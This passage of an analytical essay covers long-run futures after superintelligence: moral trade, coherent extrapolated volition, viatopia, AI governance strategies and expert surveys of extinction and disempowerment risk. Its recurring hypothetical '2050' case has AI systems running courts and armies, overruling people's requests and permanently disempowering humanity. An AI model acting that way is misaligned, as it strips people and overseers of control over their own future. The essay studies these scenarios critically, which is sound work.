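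These replies show that a contented population may be living in a future far from the best possible one, but not that it has any reason to complain. One can believe we owe later generations good lives without believing we owe them the best use of 20 billion galaxies. In the April 2026 *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a contributor warned against imagining that a future worth a tiny percentage of the best possible one must be hollow. Our world with all its pain removed might be worth that little, and most of us would be delighted to live there.

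Another objection is that the size of the loss depends on how we compare populations of different sizes, which is the subject of population ethics. Suppose the same resources could support either 10 billion people with a wellbeing of 100 each or 1,000 billion people with a wellbeing of 5 each. The total view adds up everyone's wellbeing, so the larger population is worth five times as much, 5,000 billion against 1,000 billion. A critical-level view counts only wellbeing above some minimum and subtracts any shortfall. With a minimum of 10, the smaller population is worth 900 billion and the larger one −5,000 billion, which is worse than having nobody at all.

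Moorhouse and MacAskill treat this disagreement as part of their case, because a society that acts on the wrong theory could lose almost everything, and no population size is safe under every theory. This is persuasive for anyone who thinks one of these theories is right. But someone who believes that creating happy people does not in itself make the world better has little reason to regret empty galaxies, and could see a well-run solar system as nearly the best possible outcome.

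### Would people converge on good values?

A narrow target isn't necessarily hard to hit if people aim at it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because engineers try to build them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, the next essay in the series, asks whether future people might aim at a near-best future in the same way. For that to happen, most of them would have to reach the correct moral view, or one very close to it, and want to act on it.

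People with different moral outlooks agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom. The essay's explanation is that these things are useful for almost any purpose. For example, a person who values only pleasure and one who values only knowledge both want to cure diseases. But they will want very different things once technology can create whatever either of them ultimately wants.

Superintelligent advisers could correct people's factual and logical errors, which would remove some disagreements. But future people could use AI the way politicians today use advisers, choosing ones who share their outlook and asking them how to put it into practice. Many might also refuse to act on what they would believe after a million years of reflection, because the person who held those beliefs would seem like a stranger to them.

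Greater wealth could make people more generous, since most people want only so much for themselves. The evidence so far is not encouraging. Billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. The essay calls this weak evidence, and some billionaires may be saving to give later. People could also find new selfish uses for greater wealth, such as owning galaxies as collector's items.

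The essay's central argument is a dilemma about the nature of morality. If there are objective moral truths, people may all discover them, but they could be so alien that few want to act on them. If morality instead depends on what each person would value after reflection, there is little reason to expect different people to end up with the same values. Even two people who agreed that only happiness matters would still have to agree on which experiences are happiest and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. The dilemma is strongest if only a narrow range of futures is near-best. If value levels off early, people could disagree about all of this and still reach a near-best future.

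These considerations have nevertheless made MacAskill more optimistic. In an earlier book, he put the expected value of the future, given survival, below 1% of what was possible. He raised his estimate to nearly 10% when he came across some of the arguments for convergence and trade, then settled on between 5% and 10% after studying them. Such a large revision shows how uncertain the 10% in the survival model is.

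### Trade between value systems

If people never agree, they might still bargain. A collector who cares intensely about one kind of Roman coin can end up with most of the surviving examples while owning a tiny share of the world's wealth, because other people would rather have his money. Moral trade works the same way. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way and a small minority wants to fill the universe with as much happiness as possible. If the majority kept the Milky Way and let the minority have everything else, both groups would get nearly all they wanted.

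Forethought considers trade the most likely route to a mostly great future, but it works much better for some values than for others. People for whom value levels off as resources grow are easy to satisfy because they need so little. Trade helps least between two groups whose values are both proportional to resources. Fewer futures are mostly great by their standards, and they have much less to offer each other, since each wants every galaxy for a different purpose. They could still benefit if one use of a galaxy served both groups, such as a society whose members were both blissful and wise.

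Bargaining also makes threats possible. A group that doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture them unless people who do care hand over resources. Suppose groups carry out threats that use up 1% of all resources. If good and bad things have equal weight, the total falls only two points, to 99% − 1% = 98%. If bad things weigh 100 times as much, the total is 99% − 100% = −1%, and the future is worse than extinction. Laws against threats would help, but it might be difficult to write ones that every group would accept.

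Trade could fail for more ordinary reasons. If only a few people hold power, there may be no one to bargain for the right values. A majority might also forbid what a minority values most. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* compares this to the prohibition of psychedelic drugs, which on some views are among the best things money can buy.

### One future, several verdicts

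Moorhouse and MacAskill use invented scores to show how much the value of a single future can vary between moral theories. They give common-sense utopia 0.8 out of 1 if value levels off as resources grow, and 0.0001 if value is proportional to resources. The people in it are equally happy in both cases. The scores differ because the maximum is modest in the first case, while in the second it is the value of everything that 20 billion galaxies could contain.

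This affects what people should do now. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a cautious policy with an ambitious one. The cautious policy has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of eutopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious policy has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia. If we score eutopia as 1 and use their figures for the worst feasible future as the score for dystopia, the expected values are as follows:

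| Theory | Score for dystopia | Cautious policy | Ambitious policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value is proportional to resources | −1 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Good and bad both level off | −1 | 0.77 | 0.6 |
| Only the good levels off | −10,000 | 0.77 | −999.3 |

A person unsure which theory is true might average the scores from each. If they have equal confidence in all three, common-sense utopia scores about 0.53, just enough to be mostly great. But an average makes sense only if 1 means the same amount of value in every theory, and there is no agreed way to establish that. Setting extinction at 0 and the best future at 1 in each theory strongly favours the cautious policy. Moorhouse and MacAskill find other methods more plausible. Under one of these, the policies score about equally, while another strongly favours the ambitious policy.

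### The test case

Under MacAskill's model, it is unclear whether humanity has survived in the world of 2050. He counts permanent disempowerment as a failure to survive, even if everyone is alive. But he also defines survival as avoiding a near-total loss of value, and a rich and healthy population may have avoided one. If people can never recover their power, these two criteria conflict unless life under the AI systems has almost no value.

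If value is proportional to resources, the lives of people on Earth barely affect how good the outcome is, and almost everything depends on the answer to Christiano's question about the rest of the universe. This world is a near-total loss if the AI systems leave the other galaxies empty and could be close to the best possible if they don't, though perhaps few people on Earth would notice the difference.

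If value levels off, the comfort of billions of people counts for much more, and the world of 2050 could be a triumph. It still falls short of common-sense utopia, where people are free to do almost anything. If the value of a future is the product of five factors, and this world scores 1 on four of them but 0.1 on self-government, it achieves only 10% of the possible value. The suffering of conscious AI systems could also outweigh everything good on Earth, if we count good and bad separately.

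People can gain little through trade because the AI systems need nothing from them. But the systems grant most requests, and some moral outlooks take few resources to satisfy. A person who wanted a restored natural Earth might get it by asking. Another might ask for a billion galaxies full of happy people, and whether the systems agreed would be a better measure of how good this future is than how many houses people had.

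People in 2050 may not know which moral theory is correct, so it matters whether the systems in place then would let them change course if they found out. MacAskill proposes aiming for viatopia, a state from which society can find its way to a near-best future, even though nobody yet knows what that future would be like.

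## Aiming without naming the end state

If near-best futures are rare and nobody can yet describe one, people who hope for one still need something to aim at. They could guess what one would look like, specify a procedure for finding one, or create conditions in which later generations could look for one. They could also set aside the end state and fix whatever is wrong now.

These aims differ in how much they leave open. This matters because of lock-in, which happens when institutions or values become so fixed that later generations cannot change them. People have usually been able to recover from bad ideals because rulers die, empires fall and children disagree with their parents. An AI system that never died, never changed its goals and controlled the police could prevent such recovery, and a mistake in its goals might then last as long as the system did.

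### Describing a utopia

The most direct approach is to describe the best society and build it. Its advantage is that anyone can check whether a society fits the description. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill objects that philosophers and novelists since Plato have described ideal societies that look dystopian to later readers. Each generation was confident in its own ideal, and he sees no reason to expect ours to look better to later generations.

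A utopian might give a superintelligence a favourite moral theory and have it build the ideal society. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) explains why that would be dangerous even if the machine followed its instructions. Suppose human beings have 245 separate drives and programmers copy only ten of them. The machine would then ignore the other 235. If the ten included safety but not liberty, it might protect everyone from harm by taking away their liberty. Yudkowsky also complains that people who propose such lists never include a way out in case the list is wrong.

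### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should instead work out what people would want if they understood more. He imagines a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's volition is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. An AI could extrapolate Fred's volition by modelling his mind, correcting the false beliefs in the model, and predicting what Fred would then choose.

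Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies this method to humanity. It is what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had matured together, to the extent that our wishes then agreed. Wanting to be better people matters because we have some desires we would rather not have. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred but says he is protecting others. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing. If he hated Steve less, he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky would not count it as part of Fred's volition.

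The extrapolation may be uncertain, which Yudkowsky calls spread, or Fred's wishes may contradict each other, which he calls muddle. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now. The distance is short if he would agree as soon as someone opened the boxes, medium if he would need a long education first, and long if he would find the result incomprehensible.

Under CEV, a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Yudkowsky also suggested that the AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. An 80% chance that our distant, wiser selves will treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't follow would be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecake, but a poor reason to fill people's lives with it now. Within days he had doubts about building such rules in from the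 start, because people may never agree to a better rule if every change requires a compromise.

He meant CEV as a starting point, not a permanent government. Once the AI had worked out what humanity wanted, it might replace itself with a legislature, a constitution or another kind of machine. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, it should shut down safely instead of guessing.

Yudkowsky considers whether the programmers should appoint a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and approve or veto it before the AI acts. He is certain that any good future will contain something that horrifies us, so the judge might veto a good future. Many Americans of 1800, for example, including most opponents of slavery, would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of 2000. But without a judge, people might discover a real failure only after the AI had acted.

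*What Success Might Look Like* classes CEV as a "semi-static" target, because the AI works out its own goals but always follows the same procedure. The essay favours leaving people in permanent control of what AI systems aim at, because human values are vague and keep changing, and people could still adopt a perfect fixed goal if anyone ever found one. Yudkowsky could reply that CEV can rewrite or abolish itself. But it would do so because it predicted that people would want it to, whereas under permanent human control people would have to make the decision themselves.

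The essay illustrates such control with Alice, who runs a company whose AI does research she can't follow. She can still judge how its work affects things she understands, as a shopper can tell that a kettle is broken without knowing how to make one. If Rost is right that people would lose the ability to assess a superintelligence's performance, Alice's control is less secure than it looks.

### The long reflection

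People could also do the reflecting themselves. Ord and MacAskill have proposed a long reflection, a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and debates what a good life and a flourishing society would be. This doesn't require a machine to predict what billions of people would conclude, and people can change their methods as they go. MacAskill now thinks the period might not need to be very long, because superintelligent assistants could speed up the thinking.

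A bigger worry is that people might not bother to reflect on ethics. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill observed that few people today spend much time or money on it. Some religious or political believers might use future technology to shield themselves from arguments that could weaken their beliefs. Others might accept an argument but not act on it, as many people do with arguments for vegetarianism.

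A society could also mistake a narrow ideal for the best one and stop reflecting too soon. *Viatopia and Buy-In* (Arel 2025) discusses an alternative called ongoing reflection, in which people think carefully before each major decision and never have to produce a final answer. This reduces the danger of committing to a mistake, but some decisions, such as who may settle other galaxies, could be hard to reverse even if people made them carefully.

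### Viatopia

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a broader idea, which he calls viatopia, meaning "by way of this place". He defines it as an intermediate stage at which society is "on track for a near-best future", without saying what that future would be. He compares humanity to travellers lost in the wilderness, who may not know where they should end up but can still climb to higher ground and look around.

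A footnote in the essay's newsletter version, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, makes the definition more precise. A society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least 50% of the value of being guaranteed the best feasible future. The probabilities are those that a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would assign. Three invented societies show how this works, with extinction worth 0 and the best feasible future worth 100:

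| Society | Its possible futures | Expected value | Viatopia? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughtful | 60% chance of 90, 40% chance of 5 | 56 | Yes |
| Comfortable | Certain to reach 45 | 45 | No |
| Reckless | 55% chance of 100, 45% chance of extinction | 55 | Yes |

The definition therefore depends on a society's trajectory, not on how pleasant it is to live in. It also has an awkward result, because few people would say the reckless society was on track for anything. MacAskill offers another version for people who doubt that value can be measured so exactly. It requires a very high probability of a near-best future and a very low probability of an astronomically bad one. Both the reckless society and the thoughtful one fail that test.

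MacAskill suggests what a viatopia might contain by adapting the philosopher John Rawls's idea of "primary goods", which are things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. The equivalents for a society might include wealth, scientific knowledge, very low catastrophic risk, and the ability to avoid wars and gain from trade. A viatopia should also keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and organise public debate so that better arguments win over time. Its institutions should be stable and hard to overturn. MacAskill describes the list as provisional.

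Many moral outlooks could flourish in such a society. MacAskill says one could read Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia" as a proposal for viatopia. In a meta-utopia, communities pursue different ideals, anyone may leave, and no community may impose its ideal on another. This variety would also make moral trade possible, since trade requires that several outlooks survive and that their adherents have something to offer.

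### Fixing one problem at a time

The least committed approach has no picture of where society should go. Karl Popper called it piecemeal engineering, and the futurist Kevin Kelly calls it protopianism. People find the most urgent problem, solve it, and move on to the next. They can see whether each solution worked, which no one can do with a plan for the next million years.

MacAskill compares protopianism to climbing a hill by always stepping upwards, which may lead to the top of a small hill when a much higher one is nearby. He also argues that superintelligence would create many huge problems at once, and that protopianism offers no way to rank them. If AI could soon cure most diseases, the obvious next step might be to build it as fast as possible, even if a slower approach would reduce the risk of permanent dictatorship.

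Rob Wiblin, who interviewed MacAskill for 80,000 Hours, asked whether viatopia was vacuous, since everyone would like to be in a good position to reach a good future. MacAskill conceded that it is mainly a framework but thought it led to different advice from the alternatives. A viatopian would not hand the world to a utilitarian AI, as some utopians might, and would accept slower medical progress if that reduced the risk of lock-in. That is a fair answer, although a protopian who counted dictatorship among today's urgent problems might give the same advice. Viatopians and protopians disagree most clearly about measures that solve a problem now but close off options later.

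### Directions for policy

Governments have to make policy long before anyone settles such questions. In *Public policy and superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) look for considerations that deserve more weight in long-term AI policy than in other policy areas, whatever one's political position. They group these under efficiency, allocation, population and process. An earlier version, *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*, was written for AI companies, investors and charities as well as states.

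These four might matter more than usual. Superintelligence could create enormous wealth or destroy it, and a few owners could end up with nearly all the gains. Digital minds, unlike people, could multiply within hours. Officials might also have to decide quickly about situations no government has faced.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn call their result a "vector field". If every political position is a point on a map, the field is a set of arrows showing which way to move from each point. For example, a libertarian and a socialist disagree about how much the state should redistribute. If AI is about to make the world many times richer and most labour worthless, both may have reason to move towards guaranteeing everyone a share, while still disagreeing about its size.

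Such directions help people cooperate without settling their deepest disagreements, but they don't tell people how far to go or what to do when two of them conflict. For example, efficiency may be a reason to build AI sooner, while a good process may take time. The directions also wouldn't persuade everyone. A ruler who wants only his own family to prosper has no reason to move towards sharing.

### Theories of victory for AI governance

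Lohn's theories of victory explain how one competitor could beat another. Some researchers use the same term for an account of how humanity could become safe from AI. Such an account describes a condition under which we could say the danger had passed, and a believable strategy for reaching it. The strategy must include actions people can take, so simply getting lucky does not qualify.

The condition is existential security, in which the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI is negligible, either indefinitely or for long enough that humanity can plan its future carefully. A low annual risk is not enough, because it accumulates. At 0.1% a year, the expected time to a catastrophe is 1,000 years, but the chance of one is about 10% within the first century and 63% within the first thousand years. By this standard, nuclear deterrence has not brought security from nuclear weapons, because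 it works only while every nuclear power behaves rationally. The condition should also leave humanity's options open, since a tyranny might be perfectly secure.

There are three main candidates:

- **A moratorium.** Countries agree to stop developing AI beyond some limit, and they can lift the ban if researchers find reliable safeguards.
- **An AI leviathan.** A single well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, stops anyone from building a dangerous rival. In 1945, Bertrand Russell similarly suggested that America use its nuclear monopoly to force other countries to disarm.
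- **Defensive acceleration.** Governments and companies speed up protective technologies, such as better cybersecurity, so that defence stays ahead of attack. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, coined the term.

Supporters of a moratorium usually want to control large data centres. Critics reply that this would work only for a while, because better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of capability. If that requirement halved every year, then after 20 years a dangerous system that needs a million home computers today would need about one. Enforcing a lasting moratorium would then mean confiscating or controlling every laptop and smartphone.

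One answer is that progress in methods may reach a limit before dangerous AI fits on a laptop. Another is that a temporary ban might last 10 or 20 years without controls on home computers, which could be long enough for researchers to learn how to build AI safely. MacAskill sees a further problem with a ban that covers only training. Companies could keep stockpiling chips, so if anyone broke the ban, AI would advance faster than before.

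The leviathan would make a ban easier to enforce, but only if its builders could control it, and any mistake in its design could be permanent. Defensive acceleration closes off the fewest options. But companies make money from useful products whether those products help defenders or attackers, and it is often hard to tell in advance which side a technology will help. Defensive acceleration might work best alongside a temporary moratorium.

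Existential security is also only part of viatopia. A civilisation could be safe from AI for a million years without ever asking whether it treats animals or digital minds well.

### Procedures are not neutral

Any procedure for choosing a future favours some values from the start. Yudkowsky admits this about CEV: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." CEV begins with the wishes of the people now alive and lets them decide whether chimpanzees should count, so someone who believes that animals matter as much as humans has lost an important argument before the extrapolation begins. Yudkowsky also grants that reasonable definitions of volition might lead to different results, each best by its own standard.

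Leaving the future to competitive markets is less neutral than it may look. Under this approach, governments would prevent monopolies, tax harmful side effects, and let people buy the future they want. Economic theory shows only that ideal markets are efficient, meaning that nobody could gain without someone else losing. A world in which one person lives in luxury and eight billion live in misery can be efficient. If governments first redistributed wealth in the right way, markets could reach any efficient outcome, but choosing the right redistribution requires the kind of value judgement that markets were supposed to avoid.

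Viatopia has its own bias. A society that arranges its debates so that better arguments win already favors people who think argument can settle moral questions over those who rely on revelation or tradition.

The best reply is that no alternative is neutral either, so we should prefer procedures that treat people fairly and that later generations can correct. Yudkowsky tests fairness by imagining al-Qaeda programmers who are building a superintelligence and sincerely fear making a mistake. Telling them to adopt his values would be useless, but he could tell them to consult all of humanity and look beyond what people believe today, which is also what they would want him to do. This argument is persuasive to anyone who admits they might be wrong, but a fanatic has no reason to accept it.

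Yudkowsky uses the test of correctability to explain why CEV combines everyone's wishes instead of granting each person their own. A collective procedure could later decide to let individuals go their own ways. If the AI began by granting each person's wishes separately, nobody would have the authority to change the rules for how people affect one another, so any mistake in them would be permanent.

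MacAskill makes a similar point about the American Constitutional Convention. The delegates locked in a system of government, but one that allowed free debate, experiment and amendment. Giving absolute power to one family would have closed off far more options. Even so, their constitution protected slavery, and ending slavery took a civil war. A procedure that people can amend may still entrench one group's interests for generations.

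### What it costs to keep options open

Suppose that delaying superintelligence by ten years leads to the deaths of 600 million people whom it would have saved. If we count only the 8.3 billion people now alive, the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of everyone's death by more than seven percentage points. If we also count future generations, a far smaller reduction would justify it. MacAskill accepts that the trade-off is painful but gives priority to avoiding a permanent mistake.

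Keeping options open may also take great power. If many groups could each build a dangerous AI or a biological weapon, somebody would have to stop all of them. MacAskill says many people who worry about existential risk therefore favour an intense concentration of power, a view he does not consider insane. He rejects it because any single ruler would probably have the wrong moral outlook, and people who fight their way to absolute power tend to be worse than average. Such a ruler would also have no equals to argue with, and so be less likely to notice a mistake.

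His reply shows why concentrated power is unlikely to lead to a near-best future, but not how a society without it would stop the most dangerous groups. One possible answer is to give the central authority only the power to forbid a few things, much as Yudkowsky wanted CEV to be quicker to reject than to approve. An international body might be able to shut down an illegal data centre but have no say over schools, taxes or religion. But its inspectors would still need access almost everywhere, and a body strong enough to stop a superpower might not accept limits on its own authority.

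The features MacAskill gives viatopia also conflict. A viatopia should keep many futures possible, but its institutions should be hard to overturn. Some lock-in is therefore unavoidable, because it has to rule out at least the futures in which somebody abolishes it. People who would choose such a future will see viatopia as just another utopia that others have imposed on them.

### Getting people to agree

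The companies and governments now in charge may not want any of this. One reader of MacAskill's essay objected to his frequent use of "we", arguing that if people could hold a productive discussion about where to go, they would already have done so.

Arel divides the problem into getting people to agree to reflect before they make changes that are hard to reverse, and then getting them to act on what they conclude. He is optimistic because most people are satisfied once they have enough, and advanced AI could give them far more than that. They might then accept limits on the most dangerous technologies in return for faster progress in health and education.

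He also hopes for support from the AI companies. Several of their leaders signed the 2017 Asilomar principles, which call for superintelligence to benefit everyone, and many have described hopeful futures of their own. Arel acknowledges that such statements may be for show and that competition pushes companies the other way. The 2017 signatures are also poor evidence of what the companies would do if they had superintelligence.

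Another difficulty is that a country that adopted these limits alone might fall behind its rivals, so Arel thinks viatopia would need international cooperation. Trump rejected "globalist regulation" in November 2026, which suggests that such cooperation may be far off.

The strongest reason for hope is that people can agree on a next step without agreeing on the end state. Yudkowsky wanted a starting procedure that would give people no motive to fight over it. A Muslim and an atheist who each expect to be proved right have less reason to fight over an AI that will consult everybody than over one whose builders write in their own creed. But this works only on people who need the agreement of others. Yudkowsky imagines a man called Dennis who thinks it is fair for him to own the world. If Dennis had a decisive strategic advantage, he could take the world without anyone else's agreement.

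### The test case

The world of 2050 has many of the features on MacAskill's list, although people control few of them:

| Feature | The world of 2050 |
|---|---|
| Wealth | Yes, everyone is richer than anyone is today |
| Knowledge and technology | Yes, though people may not understand much of it |
| Avoiding war | Probably, since AI systems run the armed forces |
| Gains from trade | Among people, perhaps, but the systems need nothing from them |
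| Very low catastrophic risk | Only if the systems stay benevolent |
| Many moral views flourishing | Perhaps, if the systems grant requests from every outlook |
| Options kept open | For the systems, but not for people |
| Reflection on values | People have the time, but may not use it |
| Better arguments win | Only if the systems listen to them |
| Decisions that reflect people's values | Only when the systems agree |
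| Stable institutions | Yes, since nobody can overturn them |

MacAskill defines a viatopia only by expected value, not by whether people steer their society, and he leaves open whether AI systems should have power. The world of 2050 is therefore a viatopia, even though its people don't steer it, if its AI systems are wise, keep reflecting and are likely to reach a near-best future. If the systems will only ever keep people comfortable, that world is more like the comfortable society that is certain to reach 45.

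It may also be what CEV would look like to the people living under it. The systems might refuse a request because the person would regret getting it, just as someone might refuse to give Fred box A. Someone who had just been refused could not easily tell such a system from one that merely thought it knew best. Yudkowsky expected CEV to give people's actual votes more weight as people grew wiser, and he thought a good place to live would have a few background rules that everyone could understand. If the systems of 2050 still overruled people after centuries of learning, or never explained their rules, they would not be doing what he had in mind.

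A protopian might have approved of every step that led to this world. AI judges may have cleared a backlog of cases, and AI doctors may have saved lives. Each change could have solved a real problem, yet together they left people unable to reverse any of them.

The systems may also have brought existential security by preventing anyone from building a dangerous rival. They would then be an AI leviathan that no human institution controls. Other AI systems would no longer be a danger, but humanity's safety would depend entirely on the systems that stopped them.

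## Measuring the outcome in advance

In the test case, people in 2050 can see who runs their courts and armies, but governments and companies have to choose their AI policies decades earlier. They can ask people to forecast the outcome or track a proxy, something measurable that stands in for an outcome nobody can measure directly. Either way, someone first has to define the outcome exactly.

### Surveys of AI researchers

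Early surveys asked about the long run in vague terms. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which experts gave about a one-in-three chance that superintelligence would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. This figure is a poor guide to the chance of permanent loss, because a future can be bad in many ways that leave people free to improve it.

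AI Impacts, a research group, has asked more specific questions. Since 2016, it has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them took part in October 2023. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that the questions were nearly identical to those of earlier rounds, so readers can compare the answers.

One question asked respondents to divide 100% among five possible long-run results of AI that outperforms people at every task. The worst option was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", and the median answer for it was 5%. Because extinction was only an example, some respondents may have had a milder disaster in mind. AI Impacts therefore also asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) sets out three versions of this question,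 each of which went to different respondents:

| What might cause extinction or disempowerment | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high figures. Depending on the version, 41% to 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

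The answers are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause such a disaster and should not have been rated more likely than all the ways combined. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves. Naming a mechanism may have made the outcome easier to imagine. The 100-year limit had much less effect on the answers. In a forum discussion, *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, one reader thought it far-fetched that much of the risk lay more than a century away.

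Survey respondents estimated the combined chance of extinction and permanent, severe disempowerment, but newspapers simplified this to extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines reporting that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. A respondent who expected everyone to live comfortably under AI systems they could never overrule might have answered 90% without expecting AI to kill anyone.

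The next round, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, appeared in September 2026, but the researchers had answered in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results, reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies. AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the general question about future AI advances, the median answer rose from 5% to 10% and the mean from 16.2% to 18.3%.

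The small rise in the mean is probably a better measure of how much opinion changed than the doubling of the median. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a few responses can shift the median a lot. When AI Impacts pooled all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents answered 10% or more. If slightly fewer had done so, the median would have been below 10%.

Only about 10% of the researchers replied, but in 2023 most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which makes it less likely that only worried researchers took part. AI Impacts thinks its sample underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences it draws on. The answers also predate the events of 2026. AI Impacts' *FAQ* from October 2025 addresses what Katja Grace, who leads the survey, considers misunderstandings of its methods.

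The sensitivity to wording is harder to dismiss. In the 2024 round, the combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2042 that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, the date was 2098. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the 69-year gap in the 2023 round as a framing effect. If rewording a question can move the date by half a century, the difference between 5% and 10% means little.

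The answers also depend heavily on who takes part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at a public event at Harvard gave an average of 50.5% on almost the same question as the researchers surveyed in 2023. The audience had chosen to attend a talk on the subject, and the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question. In another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in an open-ended question. This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, because someone can think a disaster has a 10% chance and still worry more about something more likely.

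### Forecasting tournaments

The Forecasting Research Institute, or FRI, took a different approach in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting political and economic events over months or a few years. They made forecasts, exchanged arguments and then revised their answers. In *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report these medians for disasters caused by AI:

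| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain alive | 0.38% | 3% |
| At least 10% of people die within five years | 2.1% | 12% |

FRI's definition of extinction allows for a few thousand survivors, and neither extinction nor its broader outcome, the death of a tenth of humanity, includes disempowerment. The superforecasters' estimate was more than five times as high for the broader outcome as for extinction, and the experts' was four times as high. The two groups still disagreed widely after months of argument. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* says the tournament put the risk of extinction from AI near 3%, but that was the AI experts' median, and the superforecasters' median was about an eighth of it.

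In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), FRI tried to find the source of this disagreement by bringing together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, more than 160 times the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%. When FRI asked about a wider range of very bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, the estimates were much closer, at 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. The sceptics mostly doubted that disaster would come soon or take the form of a sudden collapse.

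FRI has since set up a standing panel of experts and forecasters. In late spring 2026 it asked them about a catastrophe caused by AI that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to an Insider.gr report based on a Bloomberg article. That threshold makes the forecast much easier to check than one about humanity's lost potential, but it excludes the 2050 scenario, in which AI has killed nobody.

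Other researchers use "catastrophe" for much smaller events. A panel of 272 experts assembled by MIT researchers judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. As IDM explains, the panel's definition covered a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or damage to democracy or privacy on the scale of a civilisation. Hurricane Katrina's cost exceeded that financial threshold. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* reports the panel's estimate of 21.5% for the most threatening category, AI that acquires dangerous capabilities. That estimate is higher than the 12% from FRI's AI experts, despite covering only a few years, largely because a far smaller disaster counts.

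### One set of beliefs, several probabilities

The term p(doom) is short for "probability of doom". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a definition of it as the probability of "existentially catastrophic outcomes", which leaves the reader to decide what those are. Suppose a researcher, Maya, has the following beliefs about AI's effect on the world by 2100. The figures are invented.

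| Outcome | Maya's probability |
|---|---|
| AI kills everyone | 2% |
| People survive but permanently lose their influence over civilisation | 5% |
| People keep their influence but use AI so badly that most of the future's possible value is lost | 23% |
| None of these | 70% |

If an interviewer uses "doom" to mean extinction, Maya truthfully answers 2%. If the word also covers permanent disempowerment, as in AI Impacts' question, she answers 7%. If it means losing most of the value the future could have had, which she thinks would also happen in the first two outcomes, she answers 30%. Someone who agreed with MacAskill that most pleasant futures fall far short of the best might answer above 80% under the broadest definition and still think extinction very unlikely.

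The categories can overlap, so it is easy to count an outcome twice. Sienicki and Sienicki treat the permanent loss of human agency as a broad event that may include extinction, since dead people can't influence anything. Maya's 7% already includes her 2%, so adding the two would overstate her estimate of the risk.

Adding a condition to the question can change her answers even more. Suppose she thinks superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving by 2100 and that none of these losses could happen without it. If the interviewer asks how likely doom is once someone builds superintelligence, each figure doubles, and her answer for the widest definition of doom rises from 30% to 60%.

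Researchers who spoke out in September 2026 gave estimates that differed in probability, deadline and conditions. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will cause human extinction above 10%. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives his deadline as "within the next decade" in the text but "this decade" in the summary, which would mean about four years instead of ten. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50% and named no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, but only if governments did not regulate AI and companies did not agree to slow down.

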